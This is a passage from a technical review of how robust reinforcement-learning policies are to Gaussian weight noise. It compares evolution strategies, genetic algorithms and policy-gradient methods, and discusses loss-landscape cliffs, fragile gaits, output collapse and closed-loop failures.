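Wide noise can also help. ES with σ = 0.16 passed over a row of small peaks that led up to the highest one. With σ = 0.048 it moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last small one, and with σ = 0.002 it got stuck on the first. ES with σ = 0.18 could also cross a strip of zero score to reach a higher-scoring area, because some copies landed on the far side. When the researchers removed the higher-scoring area, ES stayed where it was. Finite differences with momentum, which keeps the search moving in its recent direction, also crossed the strip, but it moved into the zero-score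 area even when there was nothing beyond it.

### The humanoid experiment

Two-weight landscapes can't show whether real policies differ in this way, so Lehman and colleagues tested policies on a simulated humanoid that has to walk fast without wasting energy. They trained ten policies with each of three methods: ES, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and a genetic algorithm (GA). All the policies used the 167,000-weight network mentioned earlier. TRPO follows the gradient of the return and limits how far each update changes the policy's behaviour. The GA keeps only the best 5% of its 12,501 networks in each generation, and makes new ones by copying the survivors and adding Gaussian noise to their weights.

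If a policy barely walks, its return can't fall much when noise is added, so the researchers compared policies with similar returns of about 6,000. ES reached that return after a million training episodes and the GA after about 62 million. For each GA run, the researchers retested the 20 best networks over 100 more episodes and picked the one whose average return was closest to 6,000.

They measured each policy's unperturbed return over 1,000 episodes. Then they made 1,000 noise draws per policy and ran each noisy copy for 100 episodes. The robustness score is the median copy's return divided by the original's.

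Under noise with σ = 0.02, the ES policies scored significantly higher than those from the GA or TRPO (p < 0.01). ES had trained with this σ, which gives it an advantage. The GA had trained with σ = 0.00224, about a ninth as large, so the researchers also tested its policies at that scale. Even then, the GA policies were less robust than the ES policies under the larger noise.

The GA had needed the small σ because, with more noise, too few of the noisy copies did as well as their parents and training broke down. Lehman and colleagues note that this suggests tolerance to large perturbations is uncommon among the weights that make a humanoid walk.

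ES and the GA add the same kind of noise but use the scores differently. ES moves the weights toward regions where the noisy copies score well on average. The GA selects each network on its own score, so how well its noisy offspring perform matters only indirectly. Training with weight noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will tolerate it. TRPO policies were also significantly more robust than the GA's at both noise scales, although TRPO never perturbs the weights at random, and the paper doesn't explain why.

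This is still the most careful comparison of its kind on a walking robot. It has matched returns and a large number of noise draws, which most later work lacks. But it covers only one task and doesn't report the size of the weights. If ES produced larger weights than TRPO, the same absolute noise would have been smaller relative to the ES weights.

The median is also a poor summary when the copies either work or fail. The score is close to 1 if 49% of them fail completely and the rest are unharmed, but close to 0 if 51% fail. Lehman and colleagues partly address this by plotting the full distributions of returns for representative policies, which differ starkly between the methods.

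### The Atari experiment

In 2018, Such and colleagues tested a wider range of methods as a small part of a project to release trained Atari agents. Their seven algorithms included ES and a GA. Two others, A2C and IMPALA, are actor-critic policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions using a second estimate of how good each situation is. The remaining three, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, learn to predict the future score for each button and normally press the one with the highest prediction.

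The test used 13 games, with three independent training runs per algorithm and game. The researchers added noise only to the convolutional weights and plotted the remaining performance relative to each algorithm's own starting score and, separately, relative to the best algorithm's score on that game. The first plot covers only ten games because of the three exclusions mentioned earlier.

A2C and IMPALA were the most robust, with very similar curves. Such and colleagues had expected the evolutionary methods to be the most robust, since those methods train with weight noise. They describe the result as tentative and say that "no incontrovertible trend exists" across the games and algorithms.

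When the same agents were tested with noise in their observations, those trained by methods that learn a policy directly, including ES and the GA, lost less of their own starting performance than the value-predicting ones. So the evolutionary agents looked fairly good under observation noise but unremarkable under weight noise, which is another reason not to substitute one test for the other.

### A new comparison in 2026

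Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent repetition in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*. They studied agents whose task keeps changing, and suspected that a policy surrounded by other working policies would forget less as it adapted. They compared ES and a GA with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and several of its variants. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient method that, like TRPO, limits how much each update changes the policy.

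In most of their tests, they scale each draw of noise so that its length in every weight matrix or bias vector is a fraction r of the length of that matrix or vector. If a layer's weights have a typical size of 0.06, then r = 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.006. Scaling the noise this way removes the effect of the rescaling symmetry in ReLU networks.

A policy counts as solving a task if it achieves at least half of the best method's improvement over an untrained network. Its width is the value of r at which half of 64 noisy copies no longer solve the task. The comparison leaves out policies that failed before noise was added, because a failed policy whose noisy copies also fail would look extremely tolerant of noise. This removed 27% of the PPO policies but only 3% of the GA's.

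Across 13 settings with small ReLU networks, the median width for ES was 3.9 times that of PPO. With other thresholds in the definition of width, including a version of the median score from the humanoid experiment, the ratio ranged from 2.2 to 5.7, and ES always ranked first.

In the table of results by task, a ratio above 1 always means that the method tolerates noise better than PPO. The ratios for the two tasks with tanh networks are not on the same scale as the others, because for those tasks the researchers used absolute noise and measured how much it changed the policies' actions.

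| Task | Weights in the policy | Noise | Measured on | ES ÷ PPO | GA ÷ PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 386 | Relative | Return | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link pendulum) | 435 | Relative | Return | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | 371 | Relative | Return | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid (find a goal in a room) | 7,758 | Relative | Return | 5.6 | 2.3 |
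| HalfCheetah (run) | 19,590 | Absolute, σ = 0.03 | Actions | 1.3–1.8 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Kinetix (physics puzzles from images) | 1,128,256 | Absolute, σ = 0.03 | Actions | 1.3 | 0.85 |

By a measure based on actions, ES's lead over PPO on the ReLU networks was 6.9 times over the first three tasks and 7.4 times over the last five. PPO loses some of its ability to learn when tasks keep changing, but because ES's lead was already large early on, it probably doesn't come mainly from damage that those changes did to PPO's policies.

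Nisioti and colleagues also moved each policy along its own next training step, and further in the same direction. PPO follows gradients, so its policies might be more tolerant along the path that training takes, which would make random noise an unfair test. PPO policies failed at about the same distance in this direction as in random ones.

The GA's result on MountainCar is consistent with the humanoid experiment. On MountainCar, the researchers used a version of the GA that reduces mutation noise when the average of the population's weights performs poorly. In all forty runs, the noise was at its minimum of 0.00001 for the second half of training. The GA then no longer tested whether its networks could withstand larger changes, and its policies had about a third the width of PPO's.

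The GA did better than PPO on CartPole, Acrobot and MiniGrid, whereas the humanoid GA had done worse than TRPO. This may be because Nisioti and colleagues tested the average of the population's weights, while Lehman and colleagues tested individual networks. An average may lie further from the edges of the region of weight space where the policy works. The larger mutation noise on the simple control tasks (σ = 0.5) may also contribute.

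The evidence is weaker for the larger networks. On HalfCheetah, the closest task to the humanoid, the 2026 experiment measured the change in actions but not the loss of return, and a small change in torque can have large consequences later in the episode. At σ = 0.1, the lead of ES shrank to between 1.05 and 1.35 times and wasn't statistically significant in two of the four settings. PPO and its variants also reached higher returns there than ES, so the policies weren't matched in skill. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good HalfCheetah policies need finely tuned weights, which ES smooths over, an explanation that resembles the thinning ridge.

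The Kinetix experiments did measure the return under noise, and ES had no clear advantage. At σ = 0.02, 6% of the noisy ES copies failed a level that the original policy could solve, compared with 7% for PPO and 28% for the GA. At σ = 0.04, the shares were 23% for ES, 20% for PPO and 31% for the GA.

### How much depends on the size of the weights

In Kinetix, the comparison also depends on whether noise is measured in absolute terms or relative to the size of the weights. The root-mean-square weight was 3.1 for ES and 0.12 for PPO, so noise with σ = 0.02 is about 0.6% of a typical ES weight but 17% of a typical PPO weight. The two methods tie when every weight gets the same absolute noise, which means that PPO tolerates roughly 25 times as much noise relative to its weights.

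On HalfCheetah, by contrast, PPO's weights were about eight times as large as those from ES. Absolute noise was therefore smaller relative to PPO's weights, but ES still did slightly better. Noise scaled to the size of the weights would probably increase ES's lead.

Nisioti and colleagues chose absolute noise for these two tasks because tanh networks lack the exact rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. They argue that relative noise would just penalise large weights. This is reasonable, but absolute noise isn't neutral either, because it penalises small weights. The better choice depends on which errors matter. Rounding to a lower floating-point precision, for example, causes errors roughly proportional to each weight, whereas some hardware faults cause errors of a fixed size.

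The humanoid policies also had tanh units and received absolute noise. The ES result would still hold under relative noise if their weights were similar in size to those on HalfCheetah, but it might not if they were closer to those on Kinetix. Measuring the weights of the thirty policies would have shown which was the case.

### Why the Atari result differs

In both of the older experiments, a policy-gradient method did better than the GA. Their results conflict only on whether ES does better than policy gradients, and the experiments used different policy-gradient methods, TRPO for the humanoid and A2C and IMPALA for Atari.

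The unequal starting scores are probably the most serious problem in the Atari comparison. If random play earns 100 points, an agent that falls from 1,100 to 1,080 keeps 98% of its lead over random play, while one that falls from 150 to 130 loses the same 20 points but keeps only 60%. Weak agents can therefore look fragile, and their results are also noisy. They can also look too robust, since a crude strategy such as holding down one button may survive noise that ruins a skilled one. Such and colleagues raised the issue of starting scores for their observation-noise test and proposed repeating it with agents of human-level skill, which are among the models they released. Repeating the weight-noise test with such agents would also help.

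Seaquest, a submarine game, would be a good place to start. A2C, ES and the GA converged on similar, mediocre behaviour in it, so differences in strategy would affect the comparison less.

Which layers received the noise may also explain some of the gap. In the standard version of the Atari network, the convolutional layers hold only about 78,000 of the 1.7 million weights, less than 5%. ES trains with noise in all the weights, so its policies could be unusually tolerant of errors in the fully connected layers, or of errors in many layers at once, without being especially tolerant of errors in the convolutional layers. The MiniGrid policies in the 2026 experiment also begin with a convolutional layer, and ES did 5.6 times as well as PPO when every layer had noise. ES can therefore have an advantage in a convolutional network, but this result is little evidence about the effect of noise in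 the convolutional layers alone.

Weight size is also a plausible cause. Such and colleagues mention no adjustment for it, and they note that their version of ES penalized large weights. Nobody seems to have checked whether this penalty left ES with smaller convolutional weights than A2C. If it did, the same noise would have been larger relative to the ES weights.

The advantage of ES does not seem to be limited to continuous control. In the 2026 experiment, its largest leads were on tasks with a few discrete actions, and its lead on HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions, was small. The difference between Atari agents, which choose between buttons, and the humanoid, which sets continuous torques, therefore explains less than one might expect.

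The claim that ES finds more noise-tolerant weights than policy gradients do is well supported for small ReLU networks under relative noise and for one humanoid under absolute noise. The Atari test is too loosely controlled to count heavily against it. The Kinetix result is a better reason for doubt, because that experiment used a network with over a million weights and measured the return directly. No one appears to have exactly repeated either of the older tests in 2025 or 2026.

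### Which weights are sensitive

These experiments all add noise to whole networks or whole layers, so they don't show which individual weights matter. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this by setting selected weights to zero, rather than adding Gaussian noise, and measuring how the return changes. The study's adversarial attacks on Walker2D and HalfCheetah, described earlier, change the robot's observations, not the policy's weights.

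The researchers train PPO policies for Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. The policies are ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which gives the Walker2D policy about 173,000 weights. The researchers then remove weights with one of three filters, raising the filter's threshold step by step. A high-pass filter removes every weight whose absolute value is at or below the threshold, a low-pass filter removes those at or above it, and a pulse-wave filter removes those in a narrow band around it.

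The paper calls the removed weights fragile if the return falls, robust if it hardly changes, and antifragile if it rises. It isn't fully consistent, since one passage describes robust parameters as critical for maintaining performance.

Removing the small weights severely hurt performance in all three tasks at every threshold. Removing the largest weights sometimes helped, raising the return for Hopper and Walker2D at thresholds between about 2 and 4. The pulse-wave filter had mixed effects. On HalfCheetah, the return rose when the filter's band was between 0.3 and 1.1 and fell when the band was higher. These patterns mostly persisted when the researchers also attacked the observations, although the gains from removing large weights were somewhat smaller.

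Most of the weights in these networks are small, so even a low threshold removes most of the network. The results therefore don't show that small weights are individually more important. A fair comparison would remove equal numbers of small and large weights, or change both groups by the same total length.

The gains from removing large weights suggest that the trained weights weren't at a peak of the return. This is plausible because the Walker2D policies earned only about 2,000, which is what a robot gets for walking the whole episode at roughly 1 metre per second. Policies with so much room for improvement can get better by accident. Such gains might be much rarer in policies that earn 4,000 or more.

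Removing weights also differs greatly from adding Gaussian noise. Setting a weight of 3 to zero shifts it by 150 standard deviations at σ = 0.02, which Gaussian noise of that size would never do. Setting a weight of 0.01 to zero shifts it less than the same noise typically would. But the filter moves all the selected weights towards zero. If it removes 100,000 weights with a root-mean-square size of 0.02, the total change has a length of about 6.3. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.015 across all 173,000 weights has about the same length but a random direction, and it might do far less damage.

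A filter also produces only one altered policy at a given threshold, whereas Gaussian noise produces a different one with every draw. The filter results don't indicate how many of the noisy policies would still walk.

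## Why some perturbed policies stop working

At the same noise scale, some noisy copies of a policy still walk and others fall. To find out why, researchers have measured how return varies as the weights move away from those of a trained policy, and have examined individual episodes in which altered policies fail. Most of these studies perturb the weights with training updates, so only part of this work applies to Gaussian noise.

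### Maps of the return around a trained policy

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) measured how the return changes with a policy's weights in 27 standard environments: five simple control tasks, ten simulated-physics tasks and twelve Atari games. In each environment they trained a PPO agent, took its best checkpoint, and measured the average return on a grid of points around its weights, usually 31 by 31. The two axes of the grid are random directions in weight space.

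The directions are "filter-normalised", a technique that Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. It starts with Gaussian noise for every weight and then rescales the noise separately for each filter. In a fully connected layer, a filter is the set of weights that lead into one unit. If d is the noise for a filter and w is its trained weights, the rescaled noise is

d × ‖w‖ / ‖d‖

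which has the same length as the weights. For example, a unit with incoming weights of 0.3, −0.4 and 1.2 has a weight vector of length 1.3. If the random draw is 0.5, 1 and −1, with a length of 1.5, the rescaled noise is 0.43, 0.87 and −0.87. At the point 0.1 on the axis, the three weights move by a tenth of those amounts. This is a form of relative noise, so it avoids the rescaling problem of ReLU networks.

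Any straight line outwards from the centre of such a map shows the effect of strengthening a single noise draw. Each map contains only two independent draws and their mixtures, which is far too few to estimate what share of draws would break the policy.

The maps show that tolerance varies greatly between tasks. For the simple control tasks, the peak often covered the whole map, even though these maps extended to noise three times as large as the weights. CartPole, MountainCar and InvertedPendulum had wide plateaus at the highest return. The surface for the humanoid stand-up task was spiky, and the surfaces for games with rare rewards were mostly flat or very noisy. When Sullivan and colleagues trained 18 new agents in each of four environments, the maps for each environment looked much alike. The task therefore seems to determine much of the shape, at least when the training method stays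 the same.

The network's depth also matters. A small side experiment on three tasks, including Walker2d, compared networks with 2 to 16 layers. Deeper networks had a narrower peak, a lower one, or both.

These maps are too coarse to show how individual policies fail. Neighbouring grid points on the walker's map differ by about 7% of the length of the weights, or 0.004 for a typical weight of 0.06. Each point is also an average over at least 200,000 simulated steps, which is 200 or more episodes for the walker. On average, the standard deviation between episodes on that map was about as large as the mean return. A policy that earns 4,000 in half its episodes and nothing in the rest would have a standard deviation equal to its mean, but so would many other mixtures of returns. The map can therefore slope smoothly even where each episode either succeeds or fails.

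### Cliffs along the policy gradient

Sullivan and colleagues also measured the return along the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the return fastest. They estimated the gradient from a million simulated steps and scaled it to a length of 1. They often found cliffs, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance along this direction and then drops sharply.

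Cliffs selected for further tests had to meet a stricter rule. The return had to fall by at least 50% within a distance of 0.04, and the drop had to be at least a quarter of the range of returns in that environment's plots. The second condition keeps evaluation noise from counting as a cliff. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment, and the most extreme were in easy tasks such as CartPole and the inverted double pendulum.

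The direction of fastest improvement eventually leads to a sharp drop in reward. This is plausibly because a robot gets more reward by running faster until it runs too fast to stay upright. The gradient describes only the slope at the current weights, so it doesn't indicate the drop further along. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient and mostly miss such a drop.

Part of the contrast between the random directions and the gradient may come from the plotting method, because the two have different scales. But a difference in scale can't explain why the inverted double pendulum's return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction.

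A single cliff of this kind poses little danger under small Gaussian noise, which typically moves the weights by only about σ along any one direction. At σ = 0.01, crossing a cliff 0.04 away requires a move of at least four standard deviations toward it, which happens about once in 30,000 draws. At σ = 0.04 it happens 16% of the time, but noise that large also moves the weights a long way in every other direction. Cliffs would matter much more if a policy had them in hundreds of directions, but nobody appears to have counted them.

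To check that the cliffs were real, Sullivan and colleagues picked 12 checkpoints with cliffs and 12 without, trained briefly from each with A2C or PPO, and compared the returns before and after. They repeated this with eight combinations of learning rate and batch length.

| Method | Change in return from cliff checkpoints | Change in return from other checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
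| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C's return fell in all eight settings when it started from cliff checkpoints and rose in seven when it started from ordinary ones. PPO's limit on the size of each update may have kept it away from cliffs. But its return barely changed from ordinary checkpoints either, so it may have changed the policy less in general. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and don't know which component of PPO is responsible. Even if PPO avoids cliffs during training, its final policy can still be intolerant of noise, as its narrow widths in the 2026 comparison with ES suggest.

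### Equal returns in unequal neighbourhoods

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) examined much smaller changes to the weights. They trained simulated robots with PPO and two other algorithms, TD3 and SAC, which reuse stored experience and train the policy to choose actions that a second network rates highly. They ran each algorithm 20 times and saved 10 checkpoints per run, which gave them 600 policies. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, the same size as the example walker's network in earlier sections.

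Each policy then received 1,000 different training updates. Every update started from the same weights but used a different batch of data, which produced 1,000 slightly different copies of the policy. Each copy ran for one episode of up to 1,000 steps. The starting position was fixed, and both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, so all the variation in return came from the weights.

To measure how often an update ruins a policy, Rahn and colleagues defined the left-tail probability. If Y is the return after a random update, it is

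P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode(Y))

The mode is the most common return, estimated from the fullest of 100 histogram bins. If most copies of a walker earn about 3,000, its left-tail probability is the share that earn less than 1,500. The mode is used instead of the mean because a long tail of failures pulls the mean down to a level that few copies earn.

Many of the policies had a nonzero left-tail probability, and for some it reached roughly 10%. Policies with almost the same mean return could have very different spreads and left-tail probabilities, even when the same algorithm trained them.

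One pair of SAC policies for the one-legged hopper had similar returns but different gaits. The policy with the larger left tail hopped with a curved posture and was sometimes faster but unstable. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and rarely failed after an update. This is only one pair, but it fits the idea that some policies gain speed by operating close to a fall.

The left-tail probability misses late failures, because a robot that earns reward at a steady rate and falls after step 500 keeps more than half its return. If falls were equally likely at every moment, a left-tail probability of 10% would mean that about 19% of the copies fall before the end. The measure is also misleading when most copies fail. If 60% of the copies earn about 100 points and the rest earn about 4,000, the mode is 100 and the left-tail probability is close to zero. The measure suits single updates,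 which rarely cause more than a tenth of the copies to fail, but strong Gaussian noise needs a threshold based on the unperturbed policy.

PPO agents also showed large variation in returns after a single update in the four Atari games tested. The return distributions had different shapes there, and the left-tail probability often described them poorly.

### The moment of failure

Rahn and colleagues compared pairs of episodes to see how the failures happen. For each robot, they picked ten TD3 policies with a left-tail probability above zero. They made many copies of each policy, updated each copy once, and ran the results. From these runs they chose one successful episode, with a return within 10% of the mean, and one failed episode, with a return below half the mode.

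They plotted the total reward so far in the failing episode against the total so far in the successful one. While both robots earn reward at the same rate, the curve follows the diagonal. If each earns three points per step, for example, the curve reaches (600, 600) after 200 steps. If the robot in the failing episode then falls, its total stays at 600 while the other's rises to 3,000, so the curve becomes horizontal.

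The curves for nearly all the pairs began along the diagonal, and many then flattened abruptly. The perturbed walkers that failed kept pace with the unperturbed ones until a single misstep, then fell, ending the episode. In the paper's frame-by-frame example, the two gaits look alike until just before the fall.

The half-cheetah's episodes don't end after a fall. Its perturbed policies that failed also earned reward at the original rate at first, then got stuck in a position where they earned little. Some got out and returned to the original rate, so the perturbed network could still make the half-cheetah run. Results were similar for the hopper and a four-legged ant.

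The selection rule did not require sudden failures, since a policy can also lose half its return by moving at half speed throughout. Most of these networks had come to walk slightly differently rather than generally worse, and the difference happened to lead to a fall.

The curves show when a policy fails but not why. Two robots with equal rewards may already be in different states. A sway could grow for a hundred steps, as the error does in the one-weight controller described earlier, and barely reduce the reward until the robot tips over. The misstep may therefore be the end of a gradual process. Comparing the two robots' joint angles at each step would help show whether it is.

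In three TD3 runs each for the ant and the walker, the researchers started episodes from states that the agent had visited during training. The left tails were just as common, so the failures were not specific to the starting position.

They also tested whether a fragile policy stays fragile when another network learns to imitate it. For each robot, they trained imitators of 50 TD3 policies. The imitators earned similar returns to the originals, and their left tails were about as large on average. For the half-cheetah, the left-tail probabilities of original and imitator had a correlation of 0.98, so the fragility seems to come from the gait. For the walker, the correlation was only 0.22, which suggests that the particular weights matter too. The comparison is imperfect because the imitators received updates from an imitation objective and the originals from TD3.

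### Paths between fragile and stable policies

To see what lies between fragile and stable policies, Rahn and colleagues took pairs of TD3 policies with similar mean returns but different spreads in return, and moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. Halfway along the line, a weight that is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other is 0.4.

When both policies came from the same training run, the return stayed about the same along the line between them, even when they were more than 100,000 training steps apart. The landscape was rough around the fragile policy and gradually became smoother toward the stable one. When the policies came from different runs, the line crossed wide regions where the return collapsed.

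A larger experiment measured how often return collapses between two trained policies. For each robot, it used 500 pairs of policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs, with 100 intermediate policies on the line between each pair. The experiment estimated each intermediate policy's mean return under Gaussian weight noise with a standard deviation of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and counted a collapse when this mean fell below 10% of the worse endpoint's return. Collapses were far rarer between policies from the same run, and a smaller experiment on four Atari games gave the same result.

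Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. Averaging the weights of two runs probably also fails because the runs assign different roles to their hidden units. Unit 17, for example, may track the left knee in one network and the torso in the other, so the averaged unit tracks neither. In that case, the failure wouldn't mean that the two runs' behaviours are incompatible.

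Because these paths exist, a fragile policy can often become more stable without losing its learned skill. To find such a path without knowing a stable endpoint, the researchers added a test to TD3. Before accepting an update, the algorithm tries many possible further updates from both the current and the proposed weights. It then compares the average of the worst 10% of returns for the two sets of weights. If the proposed weights score clearly worse, it discards the update and restores the previous state of training.

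The left-tail probability wasn't used for this decision because an algorithm can reduce it by making the policy bad. If a robot always falls immediately, its usual return is already so low that no return can be much lower. The average of the worst returns penalises both that robot and one that falls occasionally.

After only 40 training steps, the left-tail probability had fallen more with this procedure than with ordinary TD3. This comparison matters because a policy chosen for its fragility will often look better after almost any change. The procedure requires many extra simulated episodes for every proposed update. The researchers measured the improvement against further TD3 updates, so it remains unknown whether the resulting policies also tolerate more Gaussian noise.

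### How much of this applies to Gaussian noise

The main limitation of this work is that most of the perturbations were single training updates. An update changes many weights together to make certain actions more likely, whereas isotropic Gaussian noise is random and equally strong in every direction.

A single training update and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0003 move the weights by a similar distance overall. TD3 and SAC used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003, which usually moves each weight by no more than about 0.0003 per update.

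Rahn and colleagues tested noise of this strength directly on just twelve pairs of policies from the same training runs, three pairs for each robot. They drew 1,000 noisy copies at each point on the line between the two policies in each pair. The mean return again stayed level or changed smoothly, but the spread of returns differed from policy to policy, so neighbourhoods are unequal under Gaussian noise too. The paper doesn't report left-tail probabilities or paired episodes for this noise. By the rough estimate in the theory section, noise this weak changes the walker's torques by only about 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1.

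Other studies disagree on whether a training update affects a policy differently from a random change of the same size. Nisioti and colleagues found that PPO policies failed at about the same distance along a training step as in random directions, which suggests that the direction matters little. Sullivan and colleagues found that direction did matter for the policy gradient. The results may differ because of how accurately the gradients were estimated. Sullivan and colleagues averaged theirs over a million steps, and they cite a 2020 study by Ilyas and others in which gradients from small samples were rarely better guides than random directions. TD3 computes each update from 256 stored steps, so its updates may be closer to random noise than to the true gradient.

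The difference in noise scale is harder to account for. The humanoid experiment used σ = 0.02, about 67 times the noise in this test. Rahn and colleagues zoomed in twice on their map of the hopper's return and found similar structure at each scale, which is consistent with the fractal landscapes that theory allows. But they zoomed in on smaller weight changes, so their result doesn't support extrapolating to larger ones.

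Two older papers on evolutionary training show more directly what larger Gaussian changes do. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) introduced a method that records the parent network's inputs and outputs, then adjusts a weight perturbation so that the outputs for those inputs change only a little. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared such a perturbation with ordinary Gaussian noise on a fraction of the weights. The policy visited very different states from its parent after ordinary noise, but nearly the same ones after the adjusted perturbation. The comparison is an illustration and gives no failure rates, but it shows Gaussian noise affecting a policy by changing the states that the robot reaches.

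Gaussian noise can probably cause the same sudden misstep as an update, because a robot near a fall responds to the torque it receives, whatever the source of the error. The failure rates measured for updates do not apply to noise, however, because they depend on the size and direction of the weight change. Repeating the paired-episode test with Gaussian noise at several scales between 0.0003 and 0.02 would measure the rates for noise.

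### When the network's output collapses

Noise can also cause a simpler failure, output collapse, in which the network's output no longer depends much on its observations. The policy is then useless before the environment has had time to amplify any errors.

OpenAI saw this failure while developing parameter noise for exploration. The agent was a DQN, which takes the action with the highest estimated score, and the noise was sometimes so extreme that the perturbed network kept choosing the same action.

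The theory section offers a possible explanation for how one action comes to dominate. Suppose the signals entering the last layer have a combined length of 10 and σ is 0.02. Each action's estimate then receives an error of about 0.2. These signals are similar in similar game situations, so the error for each action stays nearly constant. A single button press rarely matters much in a long game, so the true estimates may differ by only 0.05. Because the errors are larger than these gaps, the action with the largest positive error will be chosen in most situations, even if the errors are small compared with the estimates themselves.

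OpenAI's researchers first solved the problem of repeated actions in perturbed DQNs by giving the network a separate output for the policy, so that the noise no longer acted through the value estimates. While preparing the code for release, they found that the network worked about as well without this output. OpenAI attributes this to a change in how they rescaled the noise. Badly scaled noise can therefore cause repeated actions, but perturbing a DQN does not inevitably do so.

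A constant advantage for one action can make a policy fail even a very easy task. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes a network for MountainCar, where the car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed. The bias of one output was so large that the network chose the same action on all 200 steps, and the car never reached the flag. Training produced this failure without any added noise, but noise in the bias could have the same effect. A language model then edited the weights in one attempt, which raised the success rate from 0% to 100% over 1,024 episodes. The edited network used a standard textbook strategy, so the edit probably did more than correct the bias.

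Networks that output torques can collapse too. If the noise pushes an output far beyond its limit, the torque stays at −1 or 1 whatever the robot does.

Output collapse is easy to detect without running a simulation. An experimenter can feed a few hundred recorded observations to the perturbed network and check whether its actions still vary. This check could serve as a first filter for discarding broken draws.

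### When the actions are nearly right but the task fails

The missteps in the paired episodes are a different problem. Those networks still produced sensible actions in most states, and the failure arose from the feedback loop between the policy and its environment. A check on recorded observations can easily miss this kind of failure.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) examines a robot policy that failed after compression. The original policy, the teacher, had 12 transformer layers and controlled a simulated arm that had to put a toy aubergine in a basket. Jia kept eight of the layers and trained this smaller student for 300,000 steps. On 600 recorded trajectories, the student predicted the gripper's state with 99.6% of the teacher's accuracy and was just as accurate about the direction of movement. When the student controlled the arm itself, it succeeded in none of 72 episodes,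 compared with 40 for the teacher.

A set of 24 episodes shows where the student failed:

| Stage | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Held it for at least five steps | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

Whether a perturbed policy counts as non-functional can depend on which part of the task earns the reward. The student would retain 90% of the teacher's performance if the reward were for moving the object, but it retains none when judged by delivery.

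Jia noticed that the student's vertical commands were consistently a little too low. In four test scenes, they averaged about 7 millimetres per step below the teacher's, and about 10 millimetres below in the last third of the episode. This small bias might explain why the arm failed to lift the object.

The experiments ruled out that explanation. Adding a constant upward correction of 2 to 20 millimetres to every command never produced more than one success in 36 episodes. Blocking downward commands once the gripper began to close preserved the grasp, but the policy still succeeded in at most two episodes. Further training on the original data did not help, nor did extra recorded data from the same kind of task.

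The student recovered when Jia replaced half of its training data with 324 successful episodes that the teacher had performed in the simulator. It then succeeded in 18 of 36 episodes on scenes that were not in the new data, compared with 17 for the teacher. An otherwise identical training run without the teacher's episodes never produced more than one success. The low commands were therefore a symptom, and the more likely cause is that the student had learned the wrong responses to certain states, especially those it reached while carrying the object. The teacher's episodes differed from the old data in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference repaired the policy.

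For weight noise, the most useful result comes from a control test on the healthy teacher. Jia added the same constant corrections to its commands and counted successes out of 36:

| Error added to each vertical command | Teacher's successes |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| 2 mm | 16 |
| 4 mm | 8 |
| 6 mm | 3 |
| 8 mm or more | 0 |

A constant error of a few millimetres per step was enough to make a working policy fail. Errors from weight noise also persist across steps, so a noisy policy could fail in much the same way even though its actions look almost correct.

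However, Jia compressed the network by removing a third of its layers and retraining the rest, so the student's errors reflect what it learned rather than random noise. The study covers one student on one task, so it can't show how often a random draw would cause a similar failure. It does show that comparing actions on recorded data can miss a complete failure.

Such comparisons may rank policies in the wrong order. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested robot policies with errors in their position readings. It first measured how much a wrong reading changed each policy's actions on recorded data, where the actions couldn't affect the robot. No policy kept its apparent protection against a persistent error once it controlled the robot. Among the diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values, the one that looked most robust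 on recorded data was the most fragile in control. A plausible reason is that a policy that largely ignores a reading is protected from errors in it but can't use it to correct its own mistakes. The errors were in the readings rather than the weights, but the results are another reason to test a perturbed policy in the simulator.

The noise scale should determine which failure is more common. For the example walker, the torque errors at σ = 0.0003 are too small to make the output collapse, so nearly all failures should be loop failures. At σ = 0.1, the same rough estimate gives errors of at least 2.3, which is more than the range of allowed torques, so many outputs would stay at their limits. Between these noise scales, both kinds of failure could occur in the same set of draws.

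The time of the fall helps distinguish output collapse from loop failure. A walker whose output has collapsed usually falls within its first few strides and scores at most slightly more than random play. A walker with a loop failure can fall at any time and may earn thousands of points first. A cluster of early falls would suggest output collapse, but a strongly unstable loop can also fail quickly, so the experimenter should check whether those networks' actions still vary on recorded observations.

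## Setting the noise to reach a chosen level of performance

A noise scale σ that barely affects one network can ruin another, so an engineer who wants a copy of a policy that works half as well as the original has to try a value, measure its effect and adjust it. The engineer wants to control the return, but measuring the change in return takes many simulated episodes. The change in the policy's actions is easier to measure, because that requires only recorded observations.

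### Matching a change in actions

Plappert and colleagues add weight noise during training. A network may become more sensitive to noise as it learns, so no single σ would suit the whole run. They therefore measure a distance d between the actions of the perturbed and unperturbed policies at regular intervals and compare it with a target δ:

- if d is below δ, multiply σ by 1.01;
- otherwise, divide σ by 1.01.

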